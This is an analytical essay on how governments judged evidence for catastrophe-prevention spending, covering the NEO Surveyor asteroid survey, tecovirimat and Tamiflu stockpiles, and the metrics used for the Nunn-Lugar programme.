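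Warning time is the most important of the untested parts. The collision changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres per second. A common rule of thumb is that an asteroid drifts from its old path by three times the change in speed multiplied by the time elapsed. A lone asteroid of that size, given the same push, would take about 25 years to drift by the radius of Earth. Several spacecraft or a heavier one could shorten that time, but a survey that finds the asteroid early makes every method easier.

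DART also tested deflection on an asteroid of a size that accounts for little of the average risk. Most of the remaining expected loss in the 2017 model comes from objects around 1 km wide or larger. A 1 km asteroid has roughly 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same collision would change its speed about one three-hundredth as much. The evidence that deflection would work on asteroids that large still comes mostly from calculation.

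### A good analysis without a budget

In 2005 Congress acted on the 2003 recommendation and instructed NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by the end of 2020, but it did not provide the money. For several years NASA spent only about $4 million a year on the search. At that rate, paying for the cheapest adequate survey in the 2003 report would have taken 59 years. The report also included a more modest option, a 1-metre telescope in Hawaii, which would not have met the target but would have cost $32 million, including ten years of operation. NASA's team calculated that its benefits over that decade would be more than 130 times its cost.

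In 2010 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that NASA could not meet the deadline with the funding it had. Spending then rose to about $20 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014. The 2013 explosion over Chelyabinsk surely helped increase spending, but the first rise came before it, when NASA was also looking for an asteroid that astronauts could visit.

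When the deadline passed, astronomers had found around 10,000 objects wider than 140 metres. This was about 40% of the population estimated in 2017 but only about 10% of the population estimated in 2003, so NASA was closer to its target partly because the population estimate had fallen.

The space telescope needed for the search had been delayed for most of that time. Its designers proposed it in the mid-2000s, under the name NEOCam, and entered it in NASA's competitions for planetary science missions. It lost repeatedly to missions expected to produce more scientific discoveries, which the competitions were meant to reward. In 2019 NASA withdrew it from the competition and began treating it as a planetary defence project, now called NEO Surveyor. But in 2022 the White House proposed cutting its budget from $143 million to $40 million for the following year, and Congress restored it only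 to $90 million.

NASA formally committed to the mission in December 2022, 19 years after the first favourable analysis. It set a development budget of $1.2 billion and promised to be ready to launch by June 2028. In 2017 dollars, Stokes and colleagues had estimated a cost of $605 million to build and launch the same kind of telescope, with a half-metre mirror and infrared detectors, at the same distance from Earth. Inflation explains only part of the difference. Even so, with benefits of $420 million a year, an extra $600 million would lengthen the payback period by less than 18 months.

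By October 2026, engineers had finished the telescope's sunshade, which will keep its infrared detectors cold. The sunshade also carries 864 solar cells, according to Maglione (2026), in *Completato lo scudo solare del telescopio spaziale NEO Surveyor della NASA*. NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) shows it being inspected in a clean room at the manufacturer, BAE Systems. Under the launch contract NASA awarded SpaceX in 2025, the telescope will launch no earlier than September 2027, nearly seven years after Congress's deadline for finishing the search.

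## Drug stockpiles: animal studies and extrapolation in place of human trials

Governments store drugs against biological attacks and pandemics years before anyone has the disease. There are no patients to enrol in a trial, so officials rely on evidence from infected animals or from people with a similar disease. For smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, the United States accepted evidence from experiments on infected monkeys and rabbits. For pandemic influenza, Britain relied on trials of Tamiflu in people with ordinary influenza.

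Both substitutes for human trials were later tested, which is unusual in catastrophe prevention. In randomized trials, the smallpox drug did not help people with mpox, a related disease. Outside reviewers obtained the full reports of the Tamiflu trials and found weaker evidence than officials had assumed.

### What the Animal Rule requires

The FDA published the Animal Rule in May 2002, eight months after someone began mailing anthrax spores to American senators and journalists. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill.

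According to FDA's *Animal Rule Information*, a manufacturer can use the rule only when exposing volunteers would be unethical, field trials after real exposures have not been feasible, and no other route to approval is open. The animal evidence must then meet four conditions:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents it.
- The product works in more than one species likely to respond as humans would, unless one species is already a well-established model.
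- The outcome in animals clearly relates to the benefit people want, which usually means survival or avoiding serious illness.
- Data from animals and humans allow the manufacturer to choose an effective human dose.

The rule lets animal studies replace human trials only as evidence of efficacy. The manufacturer must still show that the product is safe in humans, and must plan studies of patients in case an attack or outbreak makes them possible. The label has to tell patients that the efficacy studies used only animals.

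GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) counted 16 approvals under the rule up to April 2022. The FDA's list now has 19: five products for anthrax, four for radiation sickness, three each for plague and smallpox, two for nerve agents, and one each for cyanide and botulism. The three additions are all variants of products already on the list, such as an intravenous version of a smallpox drug.

The evidence behind these approvals varies a great deal. Seven of the 19 are antibiotics or drugs that raise blood-cell counts, which doctors already prescribed for other conditions. Ciprofloxacin had cured bacterial infections in millions of people before the FDA approved it for plague, so the animal studies only had to show that it also worked against plague bacteria. Approval of a new drug that has never cured anyone depends much more on animal studies. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials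 are never approved, although nearly all looked promising in animals. Drugs against infections do better than most, because they attack the microbe rather than a process in the patient's body, but they still fail often.

### Choosing what to store

FDA approval does not determine what the United States stockpiles. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the Department of Homeland Security first decides whether an agent, such as anthrax or smallpox, seriously threatens national security. The health department then decides which products to develop and how much to buy. A committee of federal agencies advises it, and an office called BARDA pays for late-stage development, as GAO describes.

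The evidence about the hazard is much weaker here than for asteroids, because there have been too few attacks to estimate a rate. No modern attack has used smallpox, and only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the virus. Officials rely instead on intelligence, much of it secret, about what an enemy could do, and on models of how far an outbreak would spread. They therefore know more about how bad an attack could be than about how likely one is.

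Outsiders therefore find it hard to judge whether the priorities are right. In 2021 *The New York Times* reported that for most of the previous decade, the government had spent nearly half of the stockpile's budget of about $500 million a year on anthrax vaccine from one company. Meanwhile it had not replaced most of the masks it handed out from the stockpile in the 2009 influenza pandemic, and hospitals ran short of masks when COVID-19 arrived.

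### Tecovirimat, from monkeys to the stockpile

Tecovirimat, sold as TPOXX, blocks a protein that smallpox and its relatives use to spread from cell to cell. Its maker, SIGA Technologies, could not test it on smallpox patients because the last natural case was in 1977. The smallpox virus also does not reliably give monkeys a disease like the human one, so the company infected monkeys with mpox and rabbits with rabbitpox, which are closely related to smallpox and kill those animals.

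*Tecovirimat SIGA* (2026), a review by the European Medicines Agency, describes an experiment in which all the untreated monkeys died, while 83% survived if treatment began four days after infection and 50% if it began after six days. The drug's American label lists six treated monkeys for each starting day, so these rates represent five survivors and three. Together with the other animal studies, this is enough to show that the drug works in monkeys, but not to show how quickly the benefit fades as treatment is delayed.

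SIGA then gave the drug to healthy people to check its safety and to find a dose that produced blood levels at least as high as those that had protected the monkeys. *From neglected to notoriety*, a review of mpox research, reports that the FDA approved the drug for smallpox in July 2018 based on four studies of lethal infection in monkeys, other animal data and safety results from 359 healthy adults.

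In 2011 BARDA ordered two million courses of the smallpox drug for $433 million, with options that could have raised the total to about $2.8 billion, according to AFCEA's *SIGA Technologies Awarded Potential $2.8 Billion for Smallpox Treatment*. The drug wasn't approved until seven years later, but the purchase was legal because Project BioShield lets the government buy drugs that are still in development. The government could therefore stockpile a drug on less evidence than was required to sell it.

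A second large contract, signed in 2018, was worth up to about $600 million, bringing the total for the two to roughly $1 billion. BioSpace's *SIGA, US Government Ink $113M Procurement Deal for Smallpox, Mpox Drug* reported that the 2018 contract included a $113 million order for capsules in 2023 and another of the same size a year later.

### Two trials in mpox

In 2022 mpox spread around the world, and doctors began giving patients tecovirimat. The European Union had already approved it for mpox on the animal evidence. The United States had not, but allowed its use under a special programme. In an early series of 25 American patients, 92% had recovered by day 21, but the series had no comparison group, and mpox usually clears up by itself.

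The comparison comes from two large trials, PALM007 and STOMP, in which patients took either tecovirimat or a placebo for 14 days. The main outcome was how quickly their skin lesions healed. PALM007 enrolled hospital patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where clade I, the more dangerous type of the virus, circulates (CIDRAP, *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients*). STOMP tested the drug in seven countries against clade II, the milder type behind the 2022 outbreak (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox*).

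| | PALM007 | STOMP |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized to drug / placebo | 295 / 302 | 275 / 137 |
| Patients | 64% children; 65% with more than 100 lesions | Adults with a median of nine lesions |
| Healing, drug vs placebo | Median of 7 vs 8 days | 83% vs 84% by day 29 |

Some of the 412 people randomized in STOMP turned out not to have mpox, so the main analysis covered the 336 with confirmed infections and active lesions. At any given time, those on the drug were 0.98 times as likely to recover as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.31). The trial therefore rules out a large effect on healing but not a small one.

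Other outcomes also showed no clear benefit from the drug. Among STOMP patients who began with severe pain, average scores on an 11-point scale fell by 3.2 points with the drug and 3.1 with placebo. Tests on day 8 found no viral DNA in the lesions of 48% of treated patients and 37% of those given placebo, but the difference could have been due to chance and had almost disappeared a week later. NIAID, the US institute that funded the trial, published these figures in *Tecovirimat Is Safe but Ineffective as Treatment for Clade II Mpox* (2025).

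Two more placebo-controlled trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, also found no benefit. On 29 May 2026 the European Commission followed the EMA's advice and withdrew the drug's approval for mpox, but left its approval for smallpox in place.

### Does the failure carry over to smallpox?

The European decision looks odd at first, because regulators stopped trusting the animal studies for mpox but went on trusting them for smallpox. The monkeys had been infected with the mpox virus, so the studies tested the drug more directly against mpox than against smallpox.

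EMA had reasons for this. Patients in the trials started treatment an average of six to nine days after their symptoms began, when most already had lesions, and the drug may have come too late. The monkeys received the virus by injection into a vein, which makes them ill much faster than natural infection, so treatment on day four started at about the time their rash appeared. After a smallpox attack, doctors would be watching for the disease and could treat many patients when the rash appeared, or after exposure but before they became ill.

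The evidence for this explanation is limited. *Monkeypox Virus*, another research review, says secondary analyses of the trials suggested that early treatment might help. In PALM007, patients who started the drug within a week of their first symptoms healed slightly faster than those on placebo, while patients who started later did not. But the difference was small, and researchers who compare many subgroups will usually find one that looks better by chance.

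Mpox is also much less deadly than smallpox, which killed about 30% of unvaccinated patients. The monkey studies measured survival, but the human trials provided very little evidence about it. Five people died in each arm of PALM007, so the drug's true effect could have been anything from a 70% reduction in the risk of death to more than a tripling of it. In smallpox patients, a trial of the same size would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 30% to 20%. If smallpox returned, researchers who had prepared a trial in advance could learn within weeks whether the drug saves lives.

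The argument that patients were too mildly ill for the drug to show a benefit is weaker for PALM007 than for STOMP. STOMP gave the drug to all of its most severe cases instead of randomizing them. Most of the Congolese patients in PALM007 had severe disease, so a benefit should have been easier to detect. Their blood levels of the drug were lower than expected, and in 35% of patients the level fell below the minimum thought to be effective at some point between doses. But patients with higher levels did not heal faster, so a larger dose might not have helped.

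*Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* notes that resistant virus has emerged in patients with advanced HIV who took tecovirimat for a long time. This is one sign that the drug has some effect in people, because resistance usually spreads when a drug suppresses the viruses that lack it. Resistance is also a worry for a biodefence stockpile, since an attacker could choose a resistant strain.

CIDRAP reported on a commentary about PALM007 by Timothy Wilkin, an infectious disease specialist and STOMP investigator. Wilkin thought the Animal Rule might still be the best option against bioterrorism, but that PALM007's results "inject a note of caution", and he called for rapid field trials and research on other drugs.

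The trials should lower confidence that tecovirimat would work against smallpox, perhaps by a lot, but they do not show that storing it is a waste. Suppose there is now a one-in-five chance that the drug halves smallpox deaths, and that otherwise it does nothing. In an attack that infected 100,000 unvaccinated people, 30,000 would die without treatment, and the drug would save 3,000 of them on average. At the original price of $433 million, that is about $144,000 per life if the attack happens. If the chance of such an attack during the drug's shelf life is 10%, the cost rises to $1.4 million per expected life saved, and if it is 1%, to $14 million. US agencies typically value preventing one expected death at around $13 million, so the purchase looks good if the chance of attack is 10% and marginal if it is 1%.

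This leaves out smallpox vaccine. The United States says it has enough for everyone in the country. The evidence for the vaccine is far better than for the drug, because vaccination eradicated the disease. Quick vaccination would also leave fewer people for the drug to save.

Governments have kept buying tecovirimat. Edison Group's *SIGA Technologies* (2026), an investment note that SIGA paid for, says the company supplied $24.4 million of the intravenous drug to the US stockpile in the second quarter of 2026, completing the last order under its 2018 contract. The tender for a new contract is late, and the note attributes the delay to administration rather than to doubts about the drug. *SIGA Technologies Expands Its Canadian Footprint With a New TPOXX Contract* (Corbit, 2026), an article on an investor news site, reports that Canada awarded SIGA its second contract in two months, worth up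 to about $47 million, for capsules.

### Why Britain bought Tamiflu

Tamiflu (oseltamivir) posed a different problem. Because people catch influenza every winter, its maker, Roche, had been able to test it in thousands of patients before governments began to stockpile it. But no one could test how well it would work against a pandemic strain that did not exist yet.

British officials had sensible reasons to expect some benefit. The drug blocks neuraminidase, an enzyme that influenza viruses use to escape from infected cells, and a new strain would almost certainly use it too. Doctors could also prescribe the drug during the four to six months before a vaccine arrived. In the mid-2000s the H5N1 bird flu virus was killing about half of the people known to have caught it, and scientists feared it would start to spread easily between humans. In its 2011 pandemic strategy, the government told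 planners to prepare for a virus that made half the population ill and killed up to 2.5% of those patients, which would mean up to about 750,000 deaths.

Britain first ordered enough Tamiflu for a quarter of the population and later aimed to cover half or more. From 2006-07 to 2012-13 it spent £424 million on Tamiflu and £136 million on Relenza, an inhaled alternative.

Shortening an illness by a day would hardly justify that expense, so the case depended on the drug also preventing pneumonia, hospital admissions and deaths. The main evidence that it did came from *Impact of Oseltamivir Treatment on Influenza-Related Lower Respiratory Tract Complications and Hospitalizations* (Kaiser et al., 2003), which pooled ten trials paid for by Roche. Among patients with confirmed influenza, those given the drug had 55% fewer chest complications that led to antibiotics and 59% fewer hospital admissions.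 But journals had published only two of the ten trials in full.

### What the full trial reports contained

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, initially accepted this result. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that Cochrane's reviewers had never seen most of the trials behind the result. The reviewers asked Roche for the data, but the company agreed to release its full reports only after more than three years and a public campaign by the medical journal *The BMJ*.

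These "clinical study reports" run to hundreds or thousands of pages per trial. They include the trial's plan, its definitions of each outcome and details of individual harms, much of which a journal article leaves out. In April 2014, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues published a review of these reports, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, which covered 20 trials of Tamiflu and 26 of Relenza.

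In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. When healthy people took it as a precaution, about 3 in 100 avoided an influenza illness. Treatment made about 4 in 100 people nauseous and 5 in 100 vomit. About 1 in 100 fewer adults reported pneumonia when treated, but the trials had no common definition of pneumonia, and the effect was not clear in the trials that recorded pneumonia most carefully.

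The reviewers found no reliable evidence that Tamiflu kept adults out of hospital. Treated patients were 0.92 times as likely to be admitted as those on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 to 1.50. That interval includes both a 43% reduction and a 50% increase, so news reports were often wrong to conclude that the drug does not prevent admissions. Few of the trial patients were sick enough to need a hospital, and almost none died, so even the full reports could not show whether the drug prevents hospital admissions or deaths, the outcomes that mattered most in a pandemic.

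Dobson and colleagues (2015) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, which Roche funded indirectly through a research group. They reanalysed individual patient data from nine trials. Among patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza, 0.6% of those treated went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on placebo.

Much of the disagreement is about which patients to count. Dobson and colleagues' result on admissions covers only patients who had influenza, since an influenza drug cannot help anyone else. The Cochrane team counted everyone randomized in the trials, because doctors often treat on symptoms alone. It also suspected that Tamiflu affects the antibody tests used to confirm infection, which would make the confirmed patients in the two arms no longer comparable. In a severe pandemic, a larger share of people with symptoms would have influenza,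 which favours Dobson's approach. But both analyses included few admissions, and a handful of different outcomes would have changed the result.

### Evidence from the 2009 pandemic

Supporters of the stockpile also cited evidence from the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when doctors gave the drugs to large numbers of patients. *Effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors in reducing mortality in patients admitted to hospital with influenza A H1N1pdm09 virus infection* (Muthuri et al., 2014) used records on more than 29,000 people admitted to hospital in dozens of countries. Compared with no treatment, treatment was associated with 19% lower odds of death overall, and with about half the odds of death when it began within two days of the first symptoms. Roche helped fund this study too.

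Unlike the trials, these records include many deaths, but doctors chose whom to treat. Patients who got the drug within two days had reached a hospital quickly and probably received other good care quickly too. Others may have gone without the drug because they died before anyone could prescribe it, which would make the drug look better than it is. Muthuri and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients, but could not adjust for those the hospitals had not recorded. A halving is also about the size of the false benefit that observational studies found for hormone replacement therapy.

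England missed a chance to get better evidence in 2009 and 2010, when its telephone and online service handed out more than a million courses of antivirals. If the service had randomly assigned even a small fraction of low-risk callers to receive the drug or not, it could have measured the effect on hospital admissions within weeks, but no one had prepared such a trial.

### What Parliament found

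The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, published its report on the stockpile, *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu*, in January 2014, three months before the Cochrane review. It found no consensus on whether Tamiflu reduced complications, hospital admissions or deaths. The committee concluded that the health department's case for storing so much of the drug rested on judgement rather than on evidence of how well it would work in a pandemic. The department had also written off £74 million of Tamiflu because the health service had kept poor records of how it stored the drug.

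Officials had to rely partly on judgement, because even better trials could not have shown how severe the next pandemic would be. Pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, which suggests about a one-in-three chance of another during the ten years or so that the capsules last. If the next one would kill 50,000 people in Britain and Tamiflu would prevent a tenth of those deaths, spending £424 million would save an expected 1,700 or so lives at £250,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of public health. If the pandemic were as mild as that of 2009, which killed 457 people in Britain, the cost per life saved would be about £28 million.

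Officials could still have learned more about the drug from existing evidence, but they did not make sure they had it. The American label for Tamiflu had long carried a warning that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications of influenza, so doubt about the central claim was public before Britain placed its first order. NICE, which advises the health service on drugs, did not routinely see full study reports, and the committee found that drug regulators did not routinely share the information they received from manufacturers with NICE. Roche was to blame for withholding the reports, but a government about to spend hundreds of millions of pounds was in a strong position to insist on reading them first.

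The lack of human evidence was much more excusable for smallpox than for Tamiflu. It was impossible to test tecovirimat in smallpox patients, and the FDA said openly that it was accepting animal evidence as a substitute. When mpox made it possible to test the drug in people, public agencies paid for the trials and published the disappointing results, even though they had spent about $1 billion on the drug. Tamiflu could not be tested against a future pandemic either, as officials pointed out, but trials that had already finished could have informed the rest of what they needed to know.

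### The evidence and the stockpiles now

Later research has confirmed that Tamiflu shortens influenza, but its effect on serious illness remains uncertain. *Oseltamivir plus usual care versus usual care for influenza-like illness in primary care* (Butler and colleagues, 2020) reports a publicly funded trial with more than 3,200 patients in 15 European countries. Those who took the drug recovered about a day sooner, and older, sicker patients recovered two to three days sooner. But the patients knew whether they were taking the drug, which may have affected when they said they felt better.

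*Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula et al., 2023) pooled 15 trials of oseltamivir with about 6,300 outpatients and found no clear reduction in hospital admissions, though the confidence interval ran from a 53% reduction to a 27% increase. For patients already in hospital, a 2024 review in *The Lancet* found only low-quality trial evidence that the drug shortens their stay, and could not tell whether it saves lives. The World Health Organization advises against using it for mild influenza and gives it a weak recommendation for severe cases. British researchers have since added it to RECOVERY, the large hospital trial that identified several effective treatments for COVID-19.

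Britain has kept antivirals in its pandemic stockpile. This is defensible, since Tamiflu is cheaper now that other companies can make it, and even a modest effect on deaths would be valuable in a severe pandemic. The bigger mistake may have been to prepare so heavily for one disease. Tamiflu does nothing against a coronavirus, and in 2024 the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded that the country had planned for the wrong pandemic, because its strategy concentrated on influenza.

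## Nunn-Lugar: counting dismantled weapons and secured material

In 1991 the United States began paying to dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who proposed it, had no evidence comparable to the monkey studies supporting a smallpox drug. For most of its history, officials have judged it by counting what it destroyed or secured. The counts are impressive, but they do not measure whether the programme achieved its aim of stopping anyone from stealing, selling or using the weapons.

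### What Congress knew in 1991

In 1990 the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, more than all other countries combined. A coup by hard-line communists failed in August 1991, and by the end of December the country no longer existed. About 4,000 of its nuclear weapons were then in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, new states in deep economic trouble, according to *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012), a National Academy of Sciences review that Congress ordered.

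Researchers were working on the problem before Congress acted. The Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum, credits the idea to a team of Harvard and Stanford scholars funded mainly by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. Ashton Carter led the Harvard group and William Perry the Stanford one, and both later became secretary of defense. Carter's group wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of how control over Soviet nuclear weapons could fail if the country broke up. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) describes the study as the work of a task force that it funded through the Brookings Institution.

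That autumn Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, tried to use defence money for a broad package of Soviet aid. Many in Congress saw it as charity for an enemy, the White House gave little support, and the two men withdrew it in mid-November. Six days later Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter to brief Nunn and Lugar, and Carter stayed to draft a new bill with their staff. After he repeated the briefing to 16 senators, the Senate passed the bill by 86 to 8. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December. It let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget, well under 1% of the total.

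Congress had good evidence that the hazard was real. Carter's study explained the weaknesses of the Soviet control system, a Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy had discussed them with Lugar in person, and the August coup had shown how quickly political authority could collapse. Congress had much less evidence about how likely the hazard was to lead to harm. *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Nikitin and Woolf, 2014), a briefing for Congress, quotes the senators' warning of "a danger of seizure, theft, sale or use of nuclear weapons or components", which lists possible events without estimating their probability. Nobody knew how effectively American money would reduce the danger either, because nobody had tried anything similar.

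This standard of evidence was low but defensible, because the first sum was small, Congress could stop paying if the work went badly, and the Soviet Union would have been gone before better evidence was available.

Carnegie's influence on the bill is harder to measure than its supporters suggest. Nunn said in a speech published by the Clinton White House that Carter's report had an "astounding effect". Soskis (2013) notes in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a review of the historical sources, that some sources use the failed Nunn-Aspin proposal as a kind of control, because Congress rejected that bill before the briefing and passed a similar one just after it. But other things had changed too. Lugar had joined, which brought in Republicans, the new bill focused more on weapons, and Soviet visitors had been telling senators how serious the situation was. Soskis thinks Nunn might have passed a similar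 bill without the report, but almost certainly not as fast. Much of the evidence also comes from participants and from Carnegie itself, who had reason to remember the briefing as decisive.

### From money to fewer catastrophes

The case for the programme is a chain of reasoning from an appropriation to a prevented catastrophe, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps.

| Step in the chain | Evidence |
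|---|---|
| The money pays for equipment and work | Observed, through contracts and audits |
| The work destroys weapons or secures material | Mostly observed, where Russia allowed access |
| Theft, sale or unauthorized use becomes less likely | Mostly assumed, with some indirect evidence |
| Fewer catastrophes happen | Assumed |

Thieves did take nuclear material from former Soviet stocks. In December 1994, for example, Czech police seized 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium in Prague. Better fences, alarms and inventories should make such thefts less likely, but the programme's value depends on how much less likely.

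A simple calculation shows how little the counts can settle. By January 2011 the programme had improved security at 24 nuclear weapons storage sites. The expected number of thefts prevented each year is

24 × (p₀ − p₁)

where p₀ is the yearly chance of a theft at an average site without the improvements, and p₁ is the chance with them. If p₀ was 1 in 1,000 and the improvements halved it, they would prevent one theft every 83 years or so. If p₀ was 1 in 100,000, they would prevent one every 8,300 years. The number on the official list is 24 in both cases. To get from thefts to catastrophes, one would also need the chance that a thief could set off a stolen weapon or sell it to someone who could, and no one has measured that.

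The count also covers only the sites Americans could access. Russia kept them out of many facilities in its nuclear weapons complex, and Nikitin and Woolf write that this left large gaps in US knowledge of security there. If the closed sites were also the worst guarded, most of the original danger could have remained even after security improved at many other sites.

### The scorecard and the bill

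Lugar's office and the Pentagon published the counts as the "Nunn-Lugar scorecard". The version dated 31 January 2013 is close to a final tally for the Soviet missile force, because the programme's main agreement with Russia expired less than five months later.

| | Soviet deployment in 1991 | Scorecard, January 2011 | Scorecard, January 2013 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strategic warheads deactivated | more than 11,000 | 7,599 | 7,613 |
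| Land-based intercontinental missiles destroyed | nearly 1,400 | 791 | 910 |
| Submarine-launched missiles destroyed | 940 | 659 | 695 |
| Heavy bombers destroyed | 162 | 155 | 155 |

The 2011 scorecard also listed 32 missile submarines, 906 nuclear air-to-surface missiles, 194 nuclear test tunnels, 503 secured train shipments of nuclear weapons and 1,680 tonnes of Russian and Albanian chemical agent.

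The most quoted figure, the number of deactivated warheads, is easy to misread because a deactivated warhead has been removed from a deployed missile or bomber but still exists until someone takes it apart. A warhead in a poorly guarded store may be easier to steal than one on a missile in a silo. Destroying missiles therefore reduces the number of weapons Russia could launch at short notice, but may temporarily increase the number a thief could reach. The programme also paid for secure trains and storage to address this risk, so the figures on its scorecard are easier to interpret together than separately.

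Nunn-Lugar's greatest achievement is hard to express as a count. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the nuclear arsenals they had inherited, which were the third, fourth and eighth largest in the world. Nikitin and Woolf say that promises of American money and technical help contributed to their agreement. Other factors also contributed, including diplomatic pressure and security assurances. Since Russia's invasions of Ukraine, some people have asked whether Ukraine would have been safer if it had kept the weapons. Having three fewer nuclear-armed states probably did reduce the risk of theft and accidents, but that judgement rests on reasoning about how states behave rather than on the programme's scorecard.

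The total cost is uncertain because the work was spread across four departments. Nikitin and Woolf estimate that Congress appropriated $2.4 billion for eliminating missiles, bombers and their launchers in the four former Soviet states up to 2014. That is about $1.4 million for each missile or bomber on the 2013 scorecard, including the cost of eliminating submarines and launchers. The Energy Department's main programme for securing nuclear material cost another $6.4 billion. Together these come to $8.8 billion, excluding spending on chemical and biological weapons, border security and jobs for scientists. By 2002 the United States was spending about $1 billion a year on such work in Russia, so the total for the first two decades was probably between $10 billion and $20 billion.

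### Congress asks for better measures

In 2009 Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop ways to measure the programme's "impact and effectiveness" and to have the National Academy of Sciences review the results. Members had grown uneasy because the programme was moving from destroying weapons to training people and building laboratories, where there was less to count.

The Pentagon's report, delivered in September 2010, proposed metrics such as tonnes of chemical agent destroyed, weapons storage sites improved, people trained, miles of border with added security and the average time to negotiate an agreement. The Pentagon admitted that it could count equipment and training courses but needed better evidence that these changed what people did.

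The National Academy of Sciences found the measures reasonable for destroying weapons but only a starting point for the program's other work. The Pentagon had not ranked the measures by importance or explained how each activity reduced a threat to the United States. The reviewers asked, for example, how tracking respiratory disease in East Africa made Americans safer, and why Ukraine's interception of smuggled frozen chicken legs counted as a success. They thought the Pentagon could make a strong case for both but had not done so.

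Even the simplest measure was incomplete. The United States had helped build a plant at Shchuch'ye, Russia, to destroy nerve agent, and the Pentagon planned to count the quantity destroyed. The process was supposed to convert 99.99% of the agent, but the Pentagon did not say whether 90% would be acceptable. It also had no measure of worker safety or emissions, although its stated goal was to destroy the weapons safely.

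The National Academy of Sciences then set out a ranking of measures. A direct measure tracks the objective itself, while a proxy measure tracks something related to it. A natural measure uses a familiar unit, such as tonnes or missiles, and a constructed one uses a scale that somebody designed, such as a five-star rating for car safety. The order of preference is:

1. direct and natural
2. direct and constructed
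3. proxy and natural
4. proxy and constructed

This ranking puts directness before convenience, so a well-designed rating of a site's security would be better than an exact count of its cameras. The reviewers advised using proxies only when officials could neither break the objective into measurable tasks nor design a scale for it.

A measure's rank depends on how officials word the objective. The Academy gave the number of missiles dismantled as an example of a direct measure. It is one if the objective is to dismantle missiles, but it is a proxy if the objective is to prevent nuclear attacks. An agency can therefore make its evidence look better by choosing a more modest goal.

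The reviewers acknowledged that metrics "cannot measure something that does not happen". Officials choose proxies using a model of what causes the risk, whether or not they have written it down, and the proxies are only as good as the model. The Academy's example was cholesterol, a proxy for the risk of heart disease. Medical researchers can check that proxy by counting heart attacks, and it sometimes fails. The drug torcetrapib, for example, improved patients' cholesterol but raised their death rate. Without a similar check, a misleading proxy for nuclear theft could go unnoticed for decades.

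The Academy also considered and rejected trials. Some aid agencies were running their projects as experiments with control groups, but the reviewers thought Nunn-Lugar had too few projects for that, and that its goals and political conditions changed too often. This reasoning is convincing for the programme as a whole, but less so for some of its parts, such as equipping border posts. A country with 60 crossings could choose at random which 30 to equip first, then send testers with a harmless radioactive source through all 60 and compare how many were caught at equipped and unequipped crossings.

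Such a test would be more informative than counting seizures, since a rise in seizures could mean either better guards or more smugglers. The National Academy of Sciences recommended similar tests, with independent evaluators running exercises and surprise checks on randomly chosen parts of a system, starting before the work begins to establish a baseline. These component tests can show whether guards detect a smuggled source, but not how often real smugglers try.

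### Asking the scientists

The best evidence on whether the programme changed anyone's behaviour comes from a survey. Western governments worried that unpaid Russian weapons scientists would sell their skills, so they paid for grants to keep them in civilian work at home. But the American researchers Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber wrote in a PONARS Eurasia policy memo, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, that they had seen no evidence that these efforts were effective.

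Their own survey, which the memo discussed, was meant to fill that gap. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reported the answers of 602 physicists, biologists and chemists. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* (Ball and Gerber), a summary of a talk on the same research, the respondents worked at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied and been turned down, and 38% had never applied. The researchers asked whether they would consider moving to work in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria.

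Overall, 21% said they would. The figure was 12% among those with Western grants and 25% among those without. With half the sample in each group, these would average 18.5%, so the summary's overall and group results must come from slightly different questions or groups. If each group had about 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point gap is roughly 7 to 19 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

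Bias is a more likely explanation. The grants did not go to scientists at random, and those who won them may already have been more successful, more attached to Western colleagues or less desperate. Ball and Gerber partly addressed this by showing that people with Western grants were also less willing to go than people who had only Russian grants. Rejected applicants, who had also wanted Western money, would be a fairer comparison, but there were only about 72 of them. The grants appear to halve willingness to go, well short of the tenfold difference that Glasziou and colleagues would want before doing without a trial.

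The National Academy of Sciences cited the survey as a useful approach but warned about two other biases. People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, and respondents may give the answer they think is expected. Scientists who depended on Western grants had an obvious reason to say they would never work for North Korea. The State Department programme that funded many such grants also paid for the survey, to evaluate its own work.

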